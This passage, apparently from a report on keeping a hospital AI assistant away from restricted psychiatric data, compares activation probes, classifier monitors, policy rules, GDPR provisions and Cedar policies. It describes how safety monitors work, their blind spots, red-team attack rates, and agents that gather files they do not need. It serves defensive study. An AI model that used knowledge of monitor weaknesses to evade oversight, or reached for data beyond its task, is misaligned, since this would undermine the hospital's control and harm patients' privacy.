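| 1,000 tokens, three high scores in a row | −1.98 | 4 | 3.25 | −1.87 |

The mean misses all three texts. The maximum raises an alarm for all of them, including the text with one odd token. The moving average catches both runs of high scores and ignores the single high score. Attention gives the same results on the short texts, but in the long text the 997 other tokens outweigh the three that matter.

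### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind met the same problem on a much larger scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Gemini model. The probes check only the prompt, not Gemini's answer. Legitimate security questions make detection difficult because a student asking how a past breach worked uses much the same words as an attacker. A hospital's probe would have similar trouble with a nurse's general question about depression.

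The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones made by combining a short request with code from public repositories. The ordinary prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training an attention-based probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

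The team therefore looked for better ways to combine the scores. One design, MultiMax, replaces the attention-weighted average with the highest token score. The team selected a design that applies attention within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. A few suspicious tokens are then weighted only against their neighbours, so a long prompt doesn't dilute their effect. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that performed about as well.

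The table compares several probes with a language-model monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads and classifies each prompt. The overall error also covers other test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
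| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Attention in sliding windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The sliding windows fixed most of the failure on long prompts but produced about 12 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary long prompts. The paper states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but its results table shows a lower overall error for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro than for any probe. The stronger argument for probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

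Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic uses a probe to check Claude's answers as well as the prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which looks for information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

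The probe has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. The same harmless question can begin both a safe conversation and a dangerous one, so if every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that shared beginning a middling score. The team gave more weight in training to the tokens that already score highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Their probe reads every layer of the model because probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

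The probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. If its score passes a threshold, the software sends the conversation to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the full system marked 0.05% of all requests for refusal.

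The table compares this system with three designs that have no probe. Anthropic paid people to attack each one, and the last column shows the number of serious weaknesses they found.

| Design | Extra computing (first row = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
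| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version, and that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The probe explains much of the saving in computing but not the drop in refusals, since the two-stage design without a probe refused even fewer requests. The apparent gain in security is uncertain. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the design before it, so one more discovery on the final system would have given it the higher rate.

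Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, but users and models can still sometimes defeat activation monitors.

### Activations compared with text

A hospital choosing a monitor needs to know whether activations reveal more than the text does. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested activation probes and text monitors on the same harmful and harmless responses, written by Qwen2.5-32B. The four probes read one layer and differed in how they combined the token scores. The two text monitors were a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task and Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model designed to check text as it appears.

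The ranking score in the table is the chance that a monitor rates a complete harmful response above a complete harmless one. The other columns cover streaming, where the monitor checks a response as the model writes it. The alarm position is how much of the response the model had written when the monitor raised the alarm, in a typical case that it caught.

| Monitor | Ranking score, full response | Harmful responses caught, streaming | Position of first alarm | Harmless responses flagged, streaming |
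|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, highest window average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The text monitors were slightly better at judging complete responses. But when responses were checked as they streamed, the fine-tuned text monitor missed more than 40% of the harmful ones, even though it could rank them almost perfectly once they were finished. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful responses during streaming and raised its alarms earliest. The best probe for streaming caught nearly as many and flagged less than a third as many harmless responses. Guan and colleagues caution that an early alarm doesn't prove the monitor acted before the harmful part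 appeared.

Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as that probe. This comparison assumes the probe can reuse activations from the model writing the response. A hospital that rents a model that returns only text would have to run the text through a second model to get activations, which would eliminate the saving in computation.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether a probe could make up for weakened safety training. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on harmless examples, after which attacks on it succeeded half the time. They then used a probe that read the model's responses through a second, larger model. Blocking the responses it flagged reduced the attack success rate to 4.2%, while needless refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters could weaken the model's safety training in the same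 way.

### A monitor for private information

The monitor most relevant to restricted data tries to stop a model partway through a sentence to prevent it from disclosing private information. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attached a small neural network to a layer about 80% of the way through each model. After each new token, the network estimates the probability that the response violates someone's privacy. If the average of the last five estimates exceeds 0.9, the software interrupts the model.

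By the time the monitor raises an alarm, the model has already produced the suspect words, so the software always withholds the latest ten tokens from the user. After an alarm, the software deletes those tokens and instructs the model to reconsider, and the model continues from the last words the user saw.

The researchers trained the network on three kinds of request:

- revealing example records that an operator had placed in the model's instructions
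- guessing a person's home town, education or other attributes from their online comments
- repeating a credit card number that another user had mentioned earlier in the conversation

For each request, GPT-4.1 wrote one response that complied and one that refused. The training set had 700 samples of each kind and 700 ordinary conversations as harmless examples. The network learned from the activations at the first 50 tokens. It therefore learned to recognise when a response is starting to comply with one of these requests, but not to recognise a confidential file or check who was asking.

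On held-back examples, the monitor was about 97% accurate across four models, and in most of them it reacted within ten tokens. These examples came from the same three collections as the training examples, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the monitor would handle a different kind of leak. With the complete system in place, the models' correct guesses about personal attributes fell from 45% to 3% on average, and the share of card numbers that an attacker could recover fell from 28.8% to 1.7%. The system added about 2% to the overhead and 8% to the latency.

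The training set also appears to contain no cases in which the person asking was entitled to the private information, so the monitor might interrupt a cardholder who asks for their own number. In the hospital, it might stop the treating psychiatrist from getting a summary of the psychiatric notes.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a narrower task, detecting personally identifiable information for AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, first re-expresses the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the probes read those features. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic text and found that they generalised to real data much better than other probes. They performed about as well as language-model judges and cost much less to run. Training on synthetic text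 would suit a hospital that cannot train on real patients' notes, but a probe that detects a patient's name can't determine whether the user is allowed to see it.

### Represented, read or used

Suppose a probe raises an alarm while the hospital's assistant is drafting a letter to a patient's employer. The hospital might conclude that the model's activations represent the topic of psychiatric illness, that the assistant has read the restricted notes, or that the notes are influencing the letter. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

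The results from Google, Anthropic and Goodfire show that simple classifiers can recognise a subject or a type of content from a model's activations, often well enough to be useful.

A probe that recognises a topic doesn't establish that the assistant has read a restricted file. The sentence "The patient was treated for depression" could come from the psychiatric notes, but also from the discharge record or a message the psychiatrist typed. None of these studies tested whether a probe can tell if the same fact came from a permitted or a forbidden source. The record system's access log can provide more direct evidence, because it lists the files the system delivered to the assistant.

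It is even harder to establish whether the model is using the data, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Conversely, Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use private data without triggering the monitor. They also gave the models ordinary tasks while the instructions still contained private example records meant to guide the answers. The average quality score fell only from 43.4 to 42.0 with the monitor on, so the monitor can't have interrupted often. The models had read the private records and were probably using them, but the monitor seldom reacted because the models weren't disclosing them.

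Testing whether a model uses information requires comparing runs, as with noninterference. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studies models that carry information about earlier text forward in a set of numbers called a recurrent state. One test checks whether a probe can predict private content from that state. The other, which is the only one that tests for use, transplants the state from one conversation into a closely matched one and checks whether the model's later decisions change. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) similarly tests whether models internally distinguish appropriate from inappropriate sharing, and then whether that distinction carries over into what they disclose.

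Even proof of use wouldn't establish a violation, because the hospital's rules allow the psychiatrist to do things that they forbid the receptionist. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors' outputs depend on such rules. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400 days. They built a probe that scores a rule and a case together. Its ranking score was 0.952 with the correct rule, and 0.955 with the rule deleted or replaced by one from an unrelated field. The probe had learned what violations generally sound like and was not using the rule.

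The researchers then wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, in which each case broke one rule and complied with the other. A monitor could succeed only by comparing the case with the rule. The probes they had already built scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.50 is guessing, and the best probe trained on the new material reached 0.67. The text monitors, including one designed to apply a customer's own policy, did no better than the first group of probes, so the weakness isn't specific to monitors that read activations. A language model scored 0.85 on a sample of 40 sets when it reasoned step by step, but 0.51 on the full test when it had to answer in a single token.

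A hospital would therefore do better to leave permission decisions to software that has the user's identity, the access log and the rule. A probe can help with material that reaches the model without a label, such as a paragraph a doctor pasted into the conversation or an old summary in the assistant's memory. When the probe raises an alarm, the hospital's software can hold the letter and check whether this user may send that information to this recipient.

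## Defining forbidden processing

Software that checks whether a user may send information to a recipient needs an exact rule. The hospital's staff might all agree that the assistant should use psychiatric information only where it is needed, but that rule is too vague for a program to apply. The staff could define what is forbidden by its source ("nothing from the psychiatric folder"), its content ("nothing about mental health"), its purpose ("psychiatric information only for treatment") or the conclusion it supports ("do not infer a psychiatric diagnosis").

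The table applies these rules to six requests under three assumptions: software can apply every rule without error, a drug's name alone doesn't count as content about mental health, and the hospital enforces the conclusion rule by withholding anything that would support the inference.

| Request | Hospital wants to | Source rule | Content rule | Purpose rule | Conclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
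| Tell an employer what a psychiatrist's old email says about a patient's illness | block | allows (wrong) | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Move an appointment, using a phone number found only in the psychiatric folder | allow | blocks (wrong) | allows | allows | allows |
| Send a patient a general leaflet on depression | allow | allows | blocks (wrong) | allows | allows |
| Give a patient worse appointment times because a prescription suggests bipolar disorder | block | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) | blocks | blocks |
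| Warn a nurse that a painkiller is dangerous with the patient's lithium | allow | allows | allows | allows | blocks (wrong) |
| Put the number of therapy sessions on a bill | allow | allows | blocks (wrong) | blocks (wrong) | blocks (wrong) |

The purpose rule is wrong only once here, but software can't easily apply it because a request for a record looks the same whatever its purpose.

### Rules about the source

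The record system tracks which folder a file is in, so an ordinary permission check can enforce a source rule before the assistant reads anything. But information leaves the psychiatric folder when a psychiatrist pastes a paragraph into an email, a clerk exports notes to a spreadsheet, or a ward doctor writes "known depression" in the discharge record. The assistant can then read that information without opening the folder.

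Label tracking extends the rule to copies and summaries that the software itself makes, since they inherit their sources' labels. It doesn't cover copies made before tracking began, or text that somebody retypes. A forbidden source can also be treated as permitted if its label is missing, as it would be in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

The hospital must then decide what counts as "from this folder". If everything derived from the notes counts, the assistant can't report how many patients the hospital treated for depression last year. If statistics are exempt, a count for a ward with one patient reveals that patient's diagnosis. Even the strictest reading allows a nurse to record what a patient said about their own depression, because that information didn't come from the folder. This may be what the hospital wants, since the patient chose to tell the nurse.

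Source rules also block harmless facts stored in a restricted source. A missing phone number is a nuisance, but if the psychiatric notes hold the only record of a drug allergy, blocking access to them could lead to a patient being injured.

### Rules about the content

A content rule applies wherever the information is stored, including in a pasted email or a spreadsheet. But somebody has to decide what counts as mental health information. A discharge record might mention dementia, an overdose, poor sleep after a bereavement or nerves before an operation. Doctors prescribe amitriptyline for both depression and nerve pain, so the drug's name isn't enough to classify a record. Two psychiatrists could disagree about any of these cases. The Biosecurity Data Levels depend on a similar judgment about what an AI system could learn from a dataset.

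No one can make that judgment by hand for every passage the assistant reads, so the hospital needs a classifier, and the classifier's errors become the rule. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 passages a day, of which 200 concern mental health. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the others would give these results:

correctly blocked = 0.95 × 200 = 190

missed = 200 − 190 = 10

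wrongly blocked = 0.03 × 9,800 = 294

About 61% of the blocked passages would be harmless. The hospital could raise the threshold to block fewer of them, but more psychiatric passages would then get through. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides what the policy means in practice. That meaning can also change when a supplier updates the classifier, even if the hospital hasn't changed the policy's wording. Probes that read a model's activations make the same two kinds of error.

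Even a perfect classifier would block the leaflet on depression, because it classifies texts only by topic, while the hospital also cares whom a text concerns and who will read it.

### Rules about the purpose

Privacy laws often restrict the purposes for which data may be used. HIPAA, the US law on medical information, lets hospital staff use a patient's records for purposes such as treatment and billing, but not for gossip. Software has usually applied such rules by assuming the user's purpose instead of checking it. For example, an administrator can assign the purpose "treatment" to both the physician role and the medical records. The software then grants physicians access because the two match, even if a physician is opening a neighbour's record out of curiosity.

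*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action's purpose by the plan behind it rather than by such tags. An action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to serve that purpose as well as possible. The action can fail and still be for the purpose, as when a doctor orders a test that finds nothing. It is not for the purpose if the plan would have worked just as well without it.

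They model the plan as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions whose results are partly a matter of chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. Here the reward measures how much the action serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is:

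value = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

An action fits the purpose if no other action in the same state has a higher value. A further condition rules out actions that add no value, such as sending a record again after the diagnosis is complete.

In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician takes an X-ray, which is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the physician has to send the patient's record to the private practice, whose analysis succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 to the purpose of treatment, and the other steps are worth nothing in themselves. With γ set to 0.9, the values are:

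| Situation | Physician's choice | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray is clear | diagnose at once | 12 |
| X-ray is clear | send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| X-ray is unclear | send the record | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| X-ray is unclear | stop | 0 |

Suppose the hospital allows physicians to send records only for treatment. If the log shows that the physician sent the record after a clear X-ray, an auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule, because nobody planning only for treatment would have sent it. This conclusion depends on the model being right, since sending the record could have been justified if a second opinion would have improved the diagnosis.

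If the X-ray was unclear, the auditor learns much less. Sending the record was best for the patient, but a physician who wanted the fee would also have sent it. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance from behaviour, because some other purpose will usually explain the same actions. They think this matters little, since the physician has at least acted as the rule requires.

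The logic reverses for a rule such as "not for profit". The auditor can conclude that the physician obeyed the rule if the physician's actions don't fit any plan for maximising profit, but otherwise can't tell whether the physician obeyed it.

The paper states that the physician's whole plan would be equally good for profit, but its figures contradict this. Each referral earns 9 in the profit model, so a physician seeking profit would also send the record after a clear X-ray. An auditor couldn't tell the two motives apart from one patient with an unclear X-ray, but probably could by examining many patients.

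To check whether the definition matches what people mean by "purpose", the researchers surveyed 187 people about a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. The hospital's policy permits this only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. A definition based on results would predict the opposite answers. The survey questions mentioned the plan explicitly, which may have prompted people to think about it.

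The same model can tell staff in advance which records they may open. In one version, a physician can either read the record of a patient who might come in later or study general medical literature, which helps every patient a little. In most of the cases tested, reading the record counted as treatment only if:

benefit of reading > ((h × p + q) ÷ p) × benefit of studying

Here p is the chance that the next patient is this one, h is the number of steps for which the physician remembers what was read, and q is the chance that the next patient is someone outside the record system. With p at 0.0001, reading would have to help about 9,700 times as much as studying. A hospital could therefore instruct physicians not to open the record of anyone they have no particular reason to expect. The same instruction would suit an agent that collects files in case they prove useful, as the agents that Cao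 and colleagues tested often did.

Real hospitals are much harder to model. Raising h from 2 to 3 increased the number of states from 1,088 to 16,250 and the longest check from 27 seconds to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. Someone also has to assign a number to how much each action helps treatment, and the verdict depends on those numbers.

#### Using information for a purpose

A log shows when a record was opened, but not whether a fact from it was used. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), the same researchers extend the definition to the use of information. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner doesn't know the true state and must estimate it from observations.

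Suppose an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It can show one of three advertisements, whose rewards are:

| Advertisement | Female visitor | Male visitor | Average if gender is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that uses gender will show advertisement 1 to women and advertisement 3 to men. To define what it should do instead, the researchers merge all observations that differ only in gender and calculate the best plan from what remains, a method they call simulated ignorance. That plan is to show everyone advertisement 2, so a network that shows advertisement 1 to women and 3 to men has broken its promise not to use gender.

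The researchers give a strict and a weaker definition of compliance. The strict one requires the network to choose its plan without using the forbidden distinction. They prove that this guarantees noninterference, which means that changing the visitor's gender can't change what the network does. However, an auditor who sees only the network's behaviour can't verify compliance with the strict definition. The weaker one requires only that the behaviour be consistent with some plan that is best under simulated ignorance.

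The weaker definition leaves a gap when several plans are equally good. If advertisement 2 has two equally effective versions, the network can show one to women and the other to men. Each choice passes the audit, yet anyone who knows the pattern can infer the visitor's gender from the advertisement. The hospital's assistant could similarly reveal a diagnosis by choosing between two equally suitable meeting days. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor compare how the network treats women and men, or ensure that only one plan is best.

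With an AI system, the hospital can leave the forbidden field out of the context and let the model plan without it, instead of simulating ignorance of it. Someone must decide which fields each purpose needs before the task starts. Choosing T, the set of records a task calls for, poses the same difficulty.

### Rules about the conclusion

Leaving out the diagnosis may not keep the assistant from working it out. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder. Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients have the disorder, and that 30% of them take lithium, compared with 0.1% of other patients. If the assistant sees a lithium prescription, the probability that the patient has bipolar disorder is:

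(0.02 × 0.3) ÷ (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.86

The prescription raises the probability of the disorder from 2% to 86%. Suppose also that, among patients who take lithium, those with the disorder are 30 times as likely as the others to visit the psychiatric clinic every month. If the appointment list shows monthly visits, the probability rises above 99%. The nurse is allowed to read both the prescription and the appointments, so every permission check passes.

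Language models are good at this kind of deduction. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence. Judged against human-assigned labels, GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example, a comment about waiting to make a "hook turn" pointed to Melbourne, where drivers turn that way at many junctions. Removing obvious identifiers with an anonymisation tool did not prevent such guesses. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4 was then, so these figures probably understate what they can infer. The experiment didn't use medical records or measure how often a model would infer a diagnosis that nobody asked for.

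A rule against inferring a diagnosis therefore forbids something that may happen inside the model without leaving a trace in the text. A filter can block a reply that states the diagnosis, but not a change in tone or appointment times. The hospital could instead withhold every combination of permitted facts that makes the diagnosis likely, say above 50%, but it would then have to estimate that probability for every illness and every combination of records. It would also withhold the lithium prescription from the nurse, who needs it because ibuprofen and similar painkillers can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels.

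The hospital also has to decide whether to forbid wrong guesses. If the assistant concludes from an amitriptyline prescription that a patient with nerve pain is depressed, it has revealed no secret, but the patient may suffer the same harm as if the conclusion were true. A rule that covers only correct inferences would not cover this case.

For these reasons, a hospital can more reliably enforce a narrower rule, such as "do not state a diagnosis, or act on one, unless the record already contains it". Software can check a statement against the record. Checking whether the assistant acted on an inferred diagnosis requires comparing runs, because this again depends on how it used information.

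### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it takes place. A full description of a flow names the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable:

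| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Condition | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Family doctor | Patient | Diagnosis | In confidence, for continued care | yes |
| Psychiatrist | Employer | Patient | Diagnosis | Patient has not agreed | no |
| Psychiatrist | Employer | Patient | Fitness for work | Patient has agreed in writing | yes |
| Psychiatrist | Family doctor | Another patient with the same surname | Diagnosis | In confidence, for continued care | no |

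A source rule or a content rule would treat the first, second and fourth flows alike, because all three carry a diagnosis from the psychiatric notes.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of the theory in logic. Their norms cover who the information is about, how it is transmitted, and past and future actions, which earlier access-control languages didn't focus on. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, and a negative norm forbids it unless some condition holds. A transmission is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. For the hospital, one of each might be:

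- A psychiatrist may send a patient's diagnosis to that patient's family doctor.
- Nobody may send a diagnosis to an employer unless the patient has already agreed in writing.

A halting monitor can look up the consent before the letter is sent, but it can't guarantee that a condition about the future will be met, such as "the hospital must tell the patient afterwards".

The theory takes its norms from established practice, and there is little practice yet for AI assistants. When a nurse asks the assistant about a patient, the record also goes to the assistant, and perhaps to the company that runs the model. Patients who expect a nurse to read their discharge record may not expect a software company to receive it. The assistant may also infer a diagnosis. Nobody sent it that information, so the norms cover the diagnosis only if someone has listed which types of information reveal which others.

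### How European law defines it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines "processing" in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as any operation performed on personal data, whether automated or not, including collecting, organising and storing it. Copying psychiatric notes into a model's context is therefore processing, even if none of their text appears in the answer.

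Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). It has ten exceptions, one of which covers health care. In the terms used above, Article 9 is a content rule with exceptions that depend largely on purpose. It doesn't distinguish discharge records from psychiatric notes, because both are health data, so the hospital has to make that distinction itself.

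The word "reveals" also covers facts that can be inferred from the data. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-184/20, about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. A partner's name can disclose someone's sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. The Court ruled that publishing it was processing of sensitive data, because excluding data that reveals such facts indirectly would make the protection much less effective. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the Court's test, which covers data that reveals a sensitive fact "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing". According to Inside Privacy's *Special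 category data by inference*, the ruling applies to every sensitive category.

The Court asked what the data could reveal, not whether anyone had inferred it, which avoided the problem of detecting an inference. A lawyer can apply this test to a file before anyone opens it. But the result depends on what the available methods can infer. If a language model can infer an illness from shopping records in which a human reader would see no sign of it, more data arguably becomes sensitive each time models improve. Taken literally, the test could eventually cover most detailed records of a person's life.

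A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would have limited the stronger protection for sensitive data to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a pattern of visits to a health clinic would then no longer have counted as sensitive, while an explicit statement such as "I am Muslim" still would. Software could apply this narrower definition much more easily, but it would have excluded data that reveals a trait only through inference, which models are good at. The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal on 19 November 2025. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the umbrella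 group of European data protection authorities, was relieved.

The proposal contains an exception that would let organisations process sensitive data when they develop or operate AI systems. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept this exception but added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

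A separate provision would presume that companies training or using AI have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, so they would not need consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relays this account of the Council's text from noyb, a privacy group that opposes the change. Critics object that the provision would permit processing because of the technology involved, whereas the GDPR has so far permitted it for defined purposes. They fear that personalised advertising that now requires consent could become lawful without it if a company used AI. A hospital's promise to patients that no AI system will read their notes is also a rule about technology, but it forbids processing that the Council's text would allow.

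None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council and the European Parliament will begin talks once the Parliament has its own position. MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* gives February 2027 as the target for the vote. Until the law changes, the 2022 ruling stands, and the prohibition covers even data that reveals a sensitive trait only by deduction.

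### Translating the rule into executable policy

Whichever definition the hospital chooses, someone has to write it in a form that a program can evaluate. One option is Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released as open source in 2023. Two of the hospital's rules might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.kind == "discharge" && principal in resource.careTeam };

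forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
unless { resource.kind != "psychiatric" || principal in resource.namedClinicians };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the record. The first rule lets members of a patient's care team read the discharge record. The second forbids everyone except the named clinicians from reading psychiatric notes. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a matching "forbid" overrides every "permit".

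Missing labels are a problem here too. If a record has no "kind", Cedar can't evaluate a rule that mentions it, so it skips the rule. Skipping the "permit" is safe because the request is then refused by default, but skipping the "forbid" removes the protection. If another rule lets all clinicians read anything in a patient's file, they can all read an unlabelled psychiatric note. Cedar's validator can catch this in advance if the hospital has declared that some records may lack a kind.

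A purpose rule is just as easy to write, with a condition such as `context.purpose == "treatment"`. But Cedar can check only that the request contains the word "treatment", not whether treatment is the real purpose, so the purpose, like the user's identity, should not come from the model. Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so a rule that depends on whether the assistant has already read the notes needs other software to keep that history and supply it with each request.

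Hospital managers don't usually write code like this, so they might have a language model translate their rules. Amazon offers such a translator in AgentCore, its service for running agents. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) measured how well models do this, using Amazon's older policy language for cloud accounts. The models usually wrote valid code, but the policies often allowed the wrong requests. Models that answered directly produced a policy equivalent to the specification 45.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% for models that reasoned first. If errors were independent, a set of 20 rules translated at the higher rate would be entirely correct about 27% of the time (0.937²⁰). Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

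Translating a rule once is still safer than having a model interpret it at every request, as in Klisura and colleagues' experiment. A person can review the finished policy before it takes effect, and the policy gives the same answer whenever the same request is made. Software can also analyse it. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to determine whether two policies ever give different answers. After a change, the solver can produce a request that the new policy allows and the old one refused. A psychiatrist who can't read Cedar can still judge whether that request should be allowed, for example whether a night nurse from another ward should be able to open a particular record.

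A solver can't check whether the policy matches what the hospital meant. "Nurses may read their patients' discharge records" leaves open whether the rule covers a patient who moved to another ward an hour ago, or a nurse filling in for a colleague. A model asked to translate the sentence into code will pick an answer, and the code will look equally definite either way. Some legal rules are even harder to translate. Parts of HIPAA depend on the purpose of a disclosure or on what the sender believes, which software can't observe, and other parts don't state an operational requirement that could be turned into a formula. For those, the hospital has to write its own, more specific rule, and someone with the authority to set it has to decide what it should be.

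## Testing the controls

A hospital that has turned its rules into code still has to test whether the assistant follows them. For permission rules, software can sometimes prove whether it does for every possible request. For leaks and monitors, the hospital can only estimate from trials how often the control fails, and the estimate holds only for situations like the ones it tried.

### Permission tables and proofs

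A permission test starts with a table of users, data and actions, and the decision the hospital expects for each combination. Someone who knows what the hospital intends should fill in the decisions, because a table generated from the policy would repeat the policy's mistakes. A few rows might be:

| User | Data | Action | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse treating the patient | Discharge record | read | allow |
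| Nurse who left the ward an hour ago | Discharge record | read | refuse |
| Nurse treating the patient | Psychiatric note with no label | read | refuse |
| Named psychiatrist | Psychiatric notes | read | allow |
| Named psychiatrist | Psychiatric notes | send to an employer | refuse |

Five roles, three stores and four actions give 60 combinations, or 120 if testers try each one with a patient who is on the user's current list and one who isn't. A program with test accounts can run them all in minutes. It should send each request both through the assistant and straight to the record system, since a request blocked on one route may still succeed on the other.

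An automated proof covers every request, including combinations that nobody thought to put in a test table. When a policy written in Amazon's Cedar language changes, Cedar's solver can prove whether the old and new versions are equivalent, meaning that every request gets the same answer from both. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, found that these checks took an average of 75 milliseconds for their example policies.

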